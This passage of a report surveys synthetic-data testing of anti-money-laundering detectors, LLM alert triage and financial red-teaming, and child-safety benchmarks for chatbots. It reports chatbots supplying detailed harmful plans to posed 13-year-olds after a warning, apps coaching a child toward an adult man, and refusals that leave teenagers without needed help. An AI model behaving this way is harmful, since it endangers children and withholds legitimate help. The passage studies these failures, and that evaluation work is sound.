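Jensen and colleagues tested whether results carried over to real alerts. They trained six types of model on synthetic alerts from 2020 and tested them on synthetic and real alerts from 2021. They also trained the same types on real alerts. The table shows the percentage of the time each model would rank a randomly chosen reported alert above a randomly chosen dismissed one. Guessing would score 50.

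| Type of model | Synthetic training, synthetic test | Synthetic training, real test | Real training, real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 52.0 | 52.3 | 56.4 |
| Support vector machine | 56.3 | 54.9 | 67.6 |
| Neural network | 57.3 | 58.4 | 66.5 |
| Random forest | 62.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 |
| Boosted trees | 63.7 | 63.1 | 75.6 |
| Logistic regression | 64.1 | 64.5 | 74.8 |

SynthAML seems useful for choosing a type of model. Models trained on synthetic data ranked in the same order on real alerts as on synthetic ones. A bank that chose the top-ranked model, logistic regression, and retrained it on its own data would score less than a point below the best alternative.

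SynthAML is much less useful for training a detector for real use. On real alerts, the best model trained on synthetic data beat guessing by 14.5 points, while the best model trained on real data beat it by 25.6. This comparison may overstate the synthetic data's usefulness, because the generator had learned from all the real alerts, including those in the 2021 test. The models also used only summary statistics, such as each client's average card payment, so the experiment doesn't show whether more complex patterns carry over to real data.

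### How rarity changes the meaning of a good score

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate transactions. On a synthetic set with 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate transactions, it raises 910 alerts, of which 900 are correct. If only one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, it raises 10,890 alerts per million transactions, of which only 900, or about 8%, are correct. Most alerts were also false for the judge model with the same error rates in the section on automatic grading.

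The table applies the same two error rates to the proportions in the data sets above.

| Data | Share of positive cases | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 50% | 99% |
| SynthAML | 17% | 95% |
| BankSim | 1.2% | 52% |
| One fraud in 1,000 transactions | 0.1% | 8% |
| AMLworld, less laundering | 0.06% | 5% |

If one in 1,000 transactions is fraudulent, an investigator who can check 20 alerts a day would find one or two frauds. A bank with a million transactions a day would need about 545 such investigators to check every alert. For half of the alerts to be right, the detector would have to flag only 0.09% of legitimate transactions instead of 1%. The balanced set couldn't confirm that improvement, because its 1,000 legitimate transactions would produce only about one false alarm at the lower rate.

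A tester can correct for the wrong proportions by reweighting, as the section on rare events explained, but this works only if synthetic customers trigger false alarms as often as real ones do. Real customers sell cars for cash, receive inheritances and lend money to relatives. If the simulated ones mostly collect a salary and pay rent, the measured false alarm rate will be too low, and the error will remain in the final figure after reweighting.

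### The case for planted crimes

Altman and colleagues argue that synthetic data can be better than real data for comparing detectors because it has complete labels. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Two detectors each flag 200 accounts at a real bank:

| | Launderers already known to the bank | Launderers still unknown | Looks right in bank records | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
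| Detector A | 60 | 90 | 30% | 75% |
| Detector B | 90 | 10 | 45% | 50% |

With real data, detector B looks better because it has learned to imitate the bank's past investigations, so the bank would choose it and miss the launderers that only detector A finds. In a simulated economy, the tester knows who the criminals are and would choose detector A.

Simulation also lets testers see transactions across all banks, which no single bank can do. Altman and colleagues found that detectors generally performed better when they used every bank's transactions rather than just one bank's. To repeat this comparison with real records, a researcher would need many competing banks to cooperate.

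### Detectors that learn the simulator

A detector trained on planted crimes can learn the habits of whoever planted them. If a simulator always splits criminal money between several accounts and reunites it in one, a detector may score well by recognising that pattern. A published data set also stays fixed, while criminals change their methods once banks detect them. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes staff of the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, argues that existing synthetic data often overlooks strategic behaviour, uncertain labels and how little each bank can see.

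*TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this effect by altering only the laundering in AMLworld. Its software could add intermediaries, merge accounts, split payments between more accounts, or change amounts and times, and it learned which changes made laundering hardest to detect. The F1 score of one detector, a neural network that examines the connections between accounts, fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The same network scored 0.48 when the software had trained against a different type of detector, so the changes also worked against a model they were not designed to evade.

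But the score of the experiment's other detector, which looks at transactions one at a time, fell only from 0.40 to 0.38. When a language model made the changes without feedback from a detector, this detector's score rose to 0.46, so changes that hide some signs of a crime can apparently make others easier to detect.

Chen and colleagues also built a new data set, TransXion, with about 3 million transactions, detailed customer profiles and laundering that doesn't follow fixed templates. Five neural networks scored 0.42 to 0.49 on it and 0.91 to 0.98 on SAML-D, an older set with 17 kinds of suspicious activity. Scores that high are a reason to distrust SAML-D, but the low scores on TransXion don't prove that it is realistic. Its simulated launderers practised against a detector and got feedback on how suspicious they looked, which few real launderers get. Some real launderers probably use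 crude methods that are easier to detect.

Another way to reduce circularity is to hide some kinds of crime from the detector during training. *Project Hertha* did this with 1.8 million synthetic accounts and 308 million transactions. It was a joint project of the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. The researchers planted 2,000 money laundering schemes of ten types and kept three of the types out of the training examples. They wanted to know whether the operator of a payment system, which sees payments between all banks, could help individual banks detect laundering.

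Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. With information from the payment system, they found about 49%, a relative improvement of 12%. The improvement was 26% for types of scheme that the detectors had not seen before. This is better evidence of flexibility than a test on familiar schemes, but experts designed the unseen types too. Two of the ten types had the same "stack" shape and two others had the same "fan-in" shape, so an unseen scheme could have resembled a familiar one.

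Results on synthetic data can also differ greatly from a bank's daily experience. In Hertha, about 1% of accounts were illicit and the detectors flagged 1% of accounts, so a detector that found 44% of the illicit accounts was also right in about 44% of its alerts. Jensen and colleagues report that in real banks, 95% to 98% of alerts can be false. Real monitoring often relies on simple rules, which explains some of the gap, but a bank should not expect its own alerts to become as accurate as Hertha's.

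### Language models as investigators, advisers and agents

Language models are starting to take over work that these detectors leave to people. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tests them on deciding which laundering alerts deserve attention. Its main data set, SynthAML, is synthetic and gives only the time, direction, type and size of each transaction. A human investigator would also want to know who received the money and what the customer said about it. The ability to read such information is presumably a language model's main advantage.

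The same study also uses AMLSim, a predecessor of AMLworld, to remove one sign of laundering while leaving everything else unchanged, a test that real records can't support. For example, a model might recommend reporting a customer, giving as its reason that money returned to its starting point through three other accounts. If it still recommends a report after the tester removes that loop, the loop was probably not the real reason.

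Researchers are adapting the methods described in earlier sections to chatbots that give financial advice or move money. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) studies automated attacks on language models in finance, and *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) presents a benchmark for their expertise, autonomy and integrity. One advantage of financial tests is that testers can often measure harm in money. For example, an agent that fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated scams and loses £100 each time costs customers £2,000. An agent that fails in only five of them but loses £20,000 each time would look safer by failure rate alone, but it costs customers £100,000.

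A bank could test a payment agent with a simulated customer who wants to move all their savings to a new account because a caller claimed that the bank had been hacked. The agent should stop the payment and ask questions. Real scammers often coach their victims to lie to the bank, so the simulated customer should sometimes claim to be paying a builder. The simulated customer needs explicit instructions to lie, because simulated customers tend to be more forthcoming than people, as the shopping experiments showed. Like other stress tests, this one should also include harmless cases, in which the customer really is paying a builder.

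A program can check whether money left an account, but it can't easily check whether investment advice was good, because a fund can rise after a bad recommendation or fall after a good one. Qualified advisers therefore have to judge whether the advice suited the customer's income, debts and plans at the time.

Tests with real customers have begun in the UK, where the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), runs a programme called AI Live Testing. Its second group of firms includes Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, and the trials take place in a controlled live market (Retail Banker International, 2026). The uses include investment guidance, payments by AI agents and checks for money laundering. Testing started in April and will finish by the end of the year (FCA, 2026). An evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027, and until then people outside the programme cannot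 tell how well these systems worked for customers.

### What supervisors say

The FCA has also helped to make synthetic data. Gosland, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe one such data set in the research note *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*. It is based on anonymised records from real bank customers and includes laundering patterns that experts designed. The team added controlled randomness to protect privacy. The generator created each transaction independently, so it couldn't easily reproduce behaviour that unfolds over time. To address this, the team chose suitable synthetic accounts and embedded the laundering patterns in them.

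Gosland and colleagues found that the data closely matched the statistics of its source. They also found patterns they couldn't explain, which might have come from the planted crimes, the privacy protection or real customer behaviour. A firm could mistake such a pattern for a sign of crime and build its detector around it. They warn that firms may prepare for "yesterday's risks" and argue that synthetic data should complement live data, not replace it. As a research note, their paper doesn't necessarily represent the FCA's position.

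In *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), the FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group suggests training a model on synthetic data and testing it on real data, as Jensen and colleagues did. The group warns that results can mislead if the test data is also synthetic, or if information from the test leaks into the training data. The report is not official guidance either, and it refers firms to existing frameworks such as the model risk principles published in 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks. Testing on real data is also hard for start-ups, which often turn to synthetic data because they have no real data.

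The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work and testing programmes.

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other banking regulators, describes how banks should validate their models. One part of validation is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with real-world outcomes. Synthetic outcomes can't replace real ones in this comparison, however carefully they are chosen. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

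The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It covers a conventional fraud detector but not a chatbot that explains the detector's alerts to customers. Banks must decide how to control the excluded systems. The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices.

### The human data a bank still needs

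Investigated cases are the most valuable human data for a detector. Project Hertha found that detectors trained on confirmed past cases did far better than those that only searched for unusual behaviour. The bank should also have people investigate some randomly chosen accounts that no detector has flagged, because past alerts cover only the customers who triggered them.

Some outcomes are not known for months or years. A cardholder may notice a false charge within weeks, but a laundering investigation can last for years. The bank should therefore record what it knew at the time of each decision and update the label when the outcome is known. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent unless it asks the customer.

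Complaints reveal mistakes that transaction records don't show, such as a frozen account that left a family unable to pay rent. But they are a poor measure of how often mistakes happen. For example, a customer who received unsuitable investment advice may not complain while the market is rising.

Before a new detector replaces an old one, the bank can run both on live transactions and act only on the old one's alerts. Suppose that in one month each detector raises 2,000 alerts that the other does not. Investigators check 400 from each group without knowing which detector raised them, and confirm 60 of the new detector's alerts and 20 of the old one's. At those rates, the new detector's 2,000 alerts would include about 300 real cases and the old one's about 100. By switching, the bank would catch about 200 more cases a month without investigating more alerts.

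The comparison can't reveal crimes that both detectors miss. To look for these, the bank could plant synthetic crimes in a copy of its live data, using patterns designed by investigators who had no part in building either detector.

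## Testing systems that children use

A company can't test a chatbot on children the way a bank can test a new detector on its existing customers, because nobody is allowed to show a child harmful answers to find out how often the chatbot gives them. Records of children's conversations are also hard to get. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* that research with minors often requires a parent's consent, so the young people at highest risk are the least likely to take part. Those who do may hold back if they doubt that the researchers will keep their answers private.

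Most testers therefore replace the child with a list of written questions, a model playing a child, or an adult pretending to be one.

### Written questions

Early benchmarks borrowed heavily from tests for adults. For *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao and Afroogh (2025) assembled 200 prompts from general red-teaming collections for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. Those collections contain attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which nine-year-olds rarely make. For *SproutBench*, Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,283 prompts for ages 0 to 18 and tested 47 models on them, although few children in the youngest group (0 to 6) can type.

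*MinorBench* (2025) started from a chatbot that a middle school had used, and its prompts are hand-written. Models refused far more of the unsafe requests when their instructions said the user was 12. They still struggled with requests involving unusual dangers, such as a child asking how many helium balloons to tie to themselves. *CAREBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the medical test with almost the same name, has 500 prompts and tests for earlier stages of harm, where a model may, for example, help an adult win a child's trust without writing anything explicit. Every leading model tested had gaps.

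Many of these tests treat a refusal as the safe answer. Cha and colleagues object to this, citing a MinorBench question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party. A teenager may need the answer to help a friend, and one who is already reluctant to ask for help may not try again after a refusal.

In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) grade answers on six five-point scales, including emotional support and language suited to ages 7 to 11. They wrote 500 questions based on what parents, teachers and childcare workers had posted online. Each of 13 models answered every question in three forms: with no sign that a child was asking, with a hint such as a mention of a school friend, and with an instruction saying the user was aged 7 to 11. The hint raised the average score by 0.89 points and the instruction by 1.67.

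The judge marked 88% of the answers given without a hint as unsuited to a child's development, but the models had no way of knowing that they should write for a child. These scores show what happens when a system fails to recognise a child, but they don't show that the model can't answer one well. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports a similar pattern from KORA, an independent benchmark. All 32 models did better when they knew the child's age, by an average of 26 points out of 100.

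Herlin also found that the models with the best scores most often sent the child to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult. Counting such suggestions can mislead when a family member might be harming the child. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 answers to children in this situation. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without checking that this person was safe, and only 31% clearly recommended someone else. The answers came from 13 models, so they probably cover only five questions and the percentages are rough, but the mistake is serious enough to deserve its own criterion.

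### Simulated teenagers who push back

Teenagers may reject a chatbot's answer, and a single written question can't test how the chatbot responds when they do. *SAFE-Teen* tests this with 106 scenarios written by clinicians, in which a model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays a teenager aged 13 to 17. Once the chatbot offers help or sets a limit, the software copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reply from the simulated teenager, such as agreeing or declining to talk to a parent. The copies are identical up to that reply, so any later difference between them probably comes from it.

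The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, half of them with added instructions based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. Without the added instructions, failures rose by about 12 percentage points for both mental health diagnosis and help with substance misuse when the teenager kept pushing against a limit. With them, the rise was 10 points for diagnosis and 4 for substance misuse. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instructions and 1.6 with them.

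Some of the chatbots' written reasoning suggests why. In one case, it stated that the user had already refused counselling, so the reply should not bring it up again. The judge failed 58% of replies when the reasoning identified a risk but the plan left out something the situation required, only slightly fewer than the 66% it failed when the reasoning missed the risk. Training a chatbot only to recognise danger may therefore help little.

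The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them. A chatbot counts as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of the scenario's versions, of which there are about nine, so these figures are higher than the failure rate in a single conversation. If a chatbot had an independent 6% chance of failing in each version, it would fail in at least one version 43% of the time (1 − 0.94^9 ≈ 0.43). Real failures cluster more than this, so the rate per version is higher than 6%. In the conversations that compared accepting and declining help, chatbots without the instructions failed 20% to 24% of the time.

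With the instructions, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Telling a model that it is talking to a teenager seems to make it less likely to do things the instructions forbid, but it doesn't help the model detect indirect signs of risk.

### Whether simulated children sound like children

The evidence that SAFE-Teen's simulated teenager is realistic is mainly clinicians' opinions. Four clinicians rated ten conversations while choosing between two simulators, and they called one of them, Terra, "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the rest. No teenagers checked the replies. *VERA-MH* (2026), a suicide-risk test for chatbots, warns against relying on such ratings because clinicians know how people talk in therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

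Few studies compare synthetic data with children's own words. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compared dialogues written by GPT-4 with transcripts of real conversations. The vocabulary was fairly similar, but the sentence structure was not. The table shows the shares of utterances, children's and adults' combined, that were fragments (no verb) and complex sentences (at least two verbs).

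| | Fragments | Complex sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Real talk with children over 3 | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4 dialogue, child aged 5 | 5% | 66% |
| Real classroom talk | 31% | 27% |
| GPT-4 dialogue, child aged 10 | 2% | 75% |
| Small model trained on real transcripts | 39% | 9% |

The speakers in GPT-4's dialogues also stayed on topic more than real speakers, and the children aged five and over made few grammatical mistakes. The last row comes from a pilot in which Bunzeck and Padovani trained a small model on about 5% of the examples they had prepared from real transcripts. The pilot suggests that a modest amount of human data can correct the sentence structure, but they have not yet shown that the new dialogues make sense or suit the child's age.

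These findings are about speech, and children may type to a chatbot differently. The study also had no transcripts of teenagers talking at home, so it compared GPT-4's simulated 15-year-olds with adults.

Children can judge realism themselves if the subject is mild. In *Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026), 28 Israeli children aged 9 to 11 joined a group chat in which two AI-played children argued about a boys-only birthday party. In the 17 interviews the researchers analysed, most children said the characters sounded real, but one said "they don't talk like people, you can tell it's AI". Another had used the word "empathetic" in the chat and noticed that neither character remarked on how grown-up it sounded, which an adult reviewer could easily miss.

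In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 designed and tested AI versions of their own toys at school. When a toy said something that didn't fit, the children usually corrected it, kept going or tried again. A simulated child who gives up after one unsatisfactory answer would represent these children poorly.

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of simulated and real children's chatbot messages that covers spelling, disclosure and clues to age. Each of these can change a test's result. For example, a simulated child who mentions a teacher in the first message hints at their age, which raises the chatbot's score. If simulated children are also as forthcoming as the simulated adults in earlier sections, the tests will make chatbots look safer than they are.

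Researchers could fill much of this gap by studying harmless subjects. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) compares stories that models and German children wrote about the same pictures. A similar study could ask models and children to write to a chatbot about the same harmless problem, such as a quarrel over a game, and compare their messages. This wouldn't show how children disclose abuse, but a simulator that can't imitate a child talking about a game is unlikely to do better on a harder subject.

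### Posing as a child on live products

Tests on a model's programming interface miss the sign-up page, the filters and the app's own instructions, so some testers use the product itself while posing as a child. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers registered ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and used 20 prompts for each, covering mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. They then repeated the prompts and classed 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful, Education Week (2025) reports.

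The 1,200 responses came from three lists of 20 prompts, so each prompt was answered about 20 times. This shows that the failures were repeatable, but the test covers at most 60 situations. A campaign group chose the prompts to test the guardrails, so the 53% rate is weak evidence of what an ordinary teenager would see in a week. The individual responses are stronger evidence. According to PBS, ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then supplied a detailed plan anyway, so a judge that only looked for warnings would have passed many of these responses.

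In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a model played children aged 10 to 17 on 11 live apps, and a judge failed 47% of the 1,144 conversations. Seven apps coached a simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. KORA acknowledges that it can't be sure its simulated child talks like a real one, but some of its findings don't depend on that. Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a hotline that had closed in 2023, which would be an error whoever asked. Eight of the apps had no real way to report abuse to an authority that could act, which a tester can confirm by reading the menus.

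Comparisons between apps on a single risk are weaker because KORA ran only four conversations per risk on each app. Four passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%, since an app that fails that often would still pass all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05).

Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates media for families, also tests products by imitating young users, in single questions and longer conversations. It rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall after OpenAI added parental controls in 2025. Products change quickly, and such ratings describe only the version the testers used.

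### Recognising real teenagers

Models behave much better when they have a user's age, so it matters a great deal whether the product has that information. OpenAI began estimating users' ages on consumer accounts in January 2026, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in August, describes a mode with stronger protections. Users enter it automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

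The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. The report dates from March, and the current error rate may be lower.

An average failure rate can hide the effect of these errors. Suppose a teen mode cuts failures from 43.3% to 24.9%, as the added instructions did in SAFE-Teen, and reaches 88% of teenagers. The average failure rate is then 0.88 × 24.9% + 0.12 × 43.3%, or 27.1%, which is close to 24.9%. But the 12% whom the system misses get no benefit, and they may include many who lied about their age to avoid the restrictions.

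A company can't measure this error rate with simulated teenagers. A tester can write "I'm in ninth grade" and check whether the mode switches on, but only real accounts show how many teenagers write anything like that. To measure an error rate near 12% to within 2 percentage points, a company would need about 1,000 teenagers whose ages it has confirmed. If they all join with a parent's permission, the sample will probably include too few teenagers who hide their age. The company would also need to count the adults it mistakes for teenagers, because it could miss fewer teenagers simply by treating more people as minors.

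Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists other figures that only OpenAI could supply, including how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or used a false age, how many families have linked their accounts, and how often alerts to parents fail or arrive late. OpenAI has started to publish test results for users under 18 in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The results cover subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. The test cases are deliberately difficult, so the results are not failure rates for ordinary use.

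In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children.

### Human data that doesn't expose a child

The most direct source of human data is conversations that young people have already had. For *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained consent from parents and then agreement from the teenagers. A researcher helped each participant export their chat history during a video call, and the participant chose which parts to share. The team removed identifying details before labelling the conversations. Fifteen people aged 13 to 21 supplied 344 conversations, in which the team found seven kinds of risk that were missing from an earlier list of 84.

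Fifteen volunteers who choose what to share can't show how common a risk is. They also supplied no examples of some risks, so Yu, Liu and colleagues had models write another 1,572 conversations, then trained a filter, also called YouthSafe, on the combined data. The filter caught 89% of the risky exchanges in their test, while OpenAI's general moderation filter caught 5%.

That gap probably overstates the improvement. The researchers count some things as risky that a general filter was never meant to catch, such as a chatbot giving relationship advice. Almost three-quarters of the test was synthetic. The paper gives 8,450 as both the total number of synthetic exchanges and the number used for training, yet the test contains 2,124 synthetic exchanges. Either one of these figures is wrong or the filter was trained on part of its own test.

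Specialists can judge a chatbot's answers without any child seeing them. Cha and colleagues based scenarios on documented cases of abuse, neglect and online harm, had a model write the young person's messages, and collected real chatbot replies. Nineteen social workers, therapists and others who work with young people first said how they would respond, then assessed the replies. They valued replies that asked about the situation, made the risks clear and guided the young person towards someone they trusted. They also found replies that looked appropriate but could make things worse. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used a similar method with parents and experts, who thought aloud while they reviewed transcripts. They rated how serious each risk was and said what else they would want to know, such as the teenager's age.

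Teenagers can take part as judges if researchers control what they see. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents compared two prepared conversations about a student whose ideas a group had ignored. One chatbot spoke like a friend, and the other said openly that AI has no feelings. The conversations were 175 and 179 words long and appeared in random order. The friendly style appealed to adolescents, especially those who were socially and emotionally vulnerable. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), teenagers looked for problems in AI systems directly, using knowledge of their age group that adult testers lack.

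A company that makes a homework app could combine these methods. With consent, a panel of pupils would write the questions they and their friends might ask, without seeing any answers. The app would answer offline, and teachers and child psychologists would grade the results. The panel could then read some of the safe answers and say which ones they would ignore. For subjects too painful to raise with the panel, the company could rely on incident reports and interviews with clinicians and families.

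The company could also replay old conversations with a new model, as OpenAI does for adults. It should do this only if it has a legal basis for using minors' records, removes identifying details first, and lets few people read them. Somebody must be responsible for acting if a reviewer finds a child in danger, so the company needs to decide beforehand whether it will be able to trace the account. Outside researchers can't currently run such replays, which is why Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data.

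### Sexual abuse material

Testers can write scenarios to check how a chatbot responds to early signs of grooming without creating anything illegal. Arif and colleagues based theirs on patterns in news coverage rather than victims' records, and a child psychologist confirmed that similar concerns arise in practice. Yu, Liu and colleagues used models that refused to write examples on the most severe subjects, and they decided on ethical grounds not to write them by hand.

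Testing whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material can itself break the law. In the UK, making or possessing such images is a crime, and developers have no general defence for doing so to test their own models. In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run these tests. The tests would remain illegal for anyone without authorisation.

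### Dependence, wellbeing and development

Tests with simulated children can prove that a safeguard fails in a particular scenario and help developers check a repair. They don't measure whether real children become lonely, lose interest in their friends or learn less at school. In SAFE-Teen, a failure on emotional dependence means that the chatbot's replies broke a rule against encouraging dependence. SAFE-Teen's conversations have at most 20 exchanges and can't show how many teenagers would become dependent.

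Short studies with real children also leave much unanswered. After one session with Lilo, children rated their ability to cope with unpleasant messages at 5.8, up from 4.9. But the study had no control group, and the researchers didn't follow the children to see how they handled a real quarrel.

To learn about lasting effects, researchers have to follow young people who already use these systems. When a company can't give everyone a new protection, such as break reminders, at once, it could choose at random which accounts get it first, then compare sleep, time with friends and reliance on the chatbot among consenting families in both groups. Protections against immediate danger should go to every child at the same time, even though that makes their effect harder to measure.
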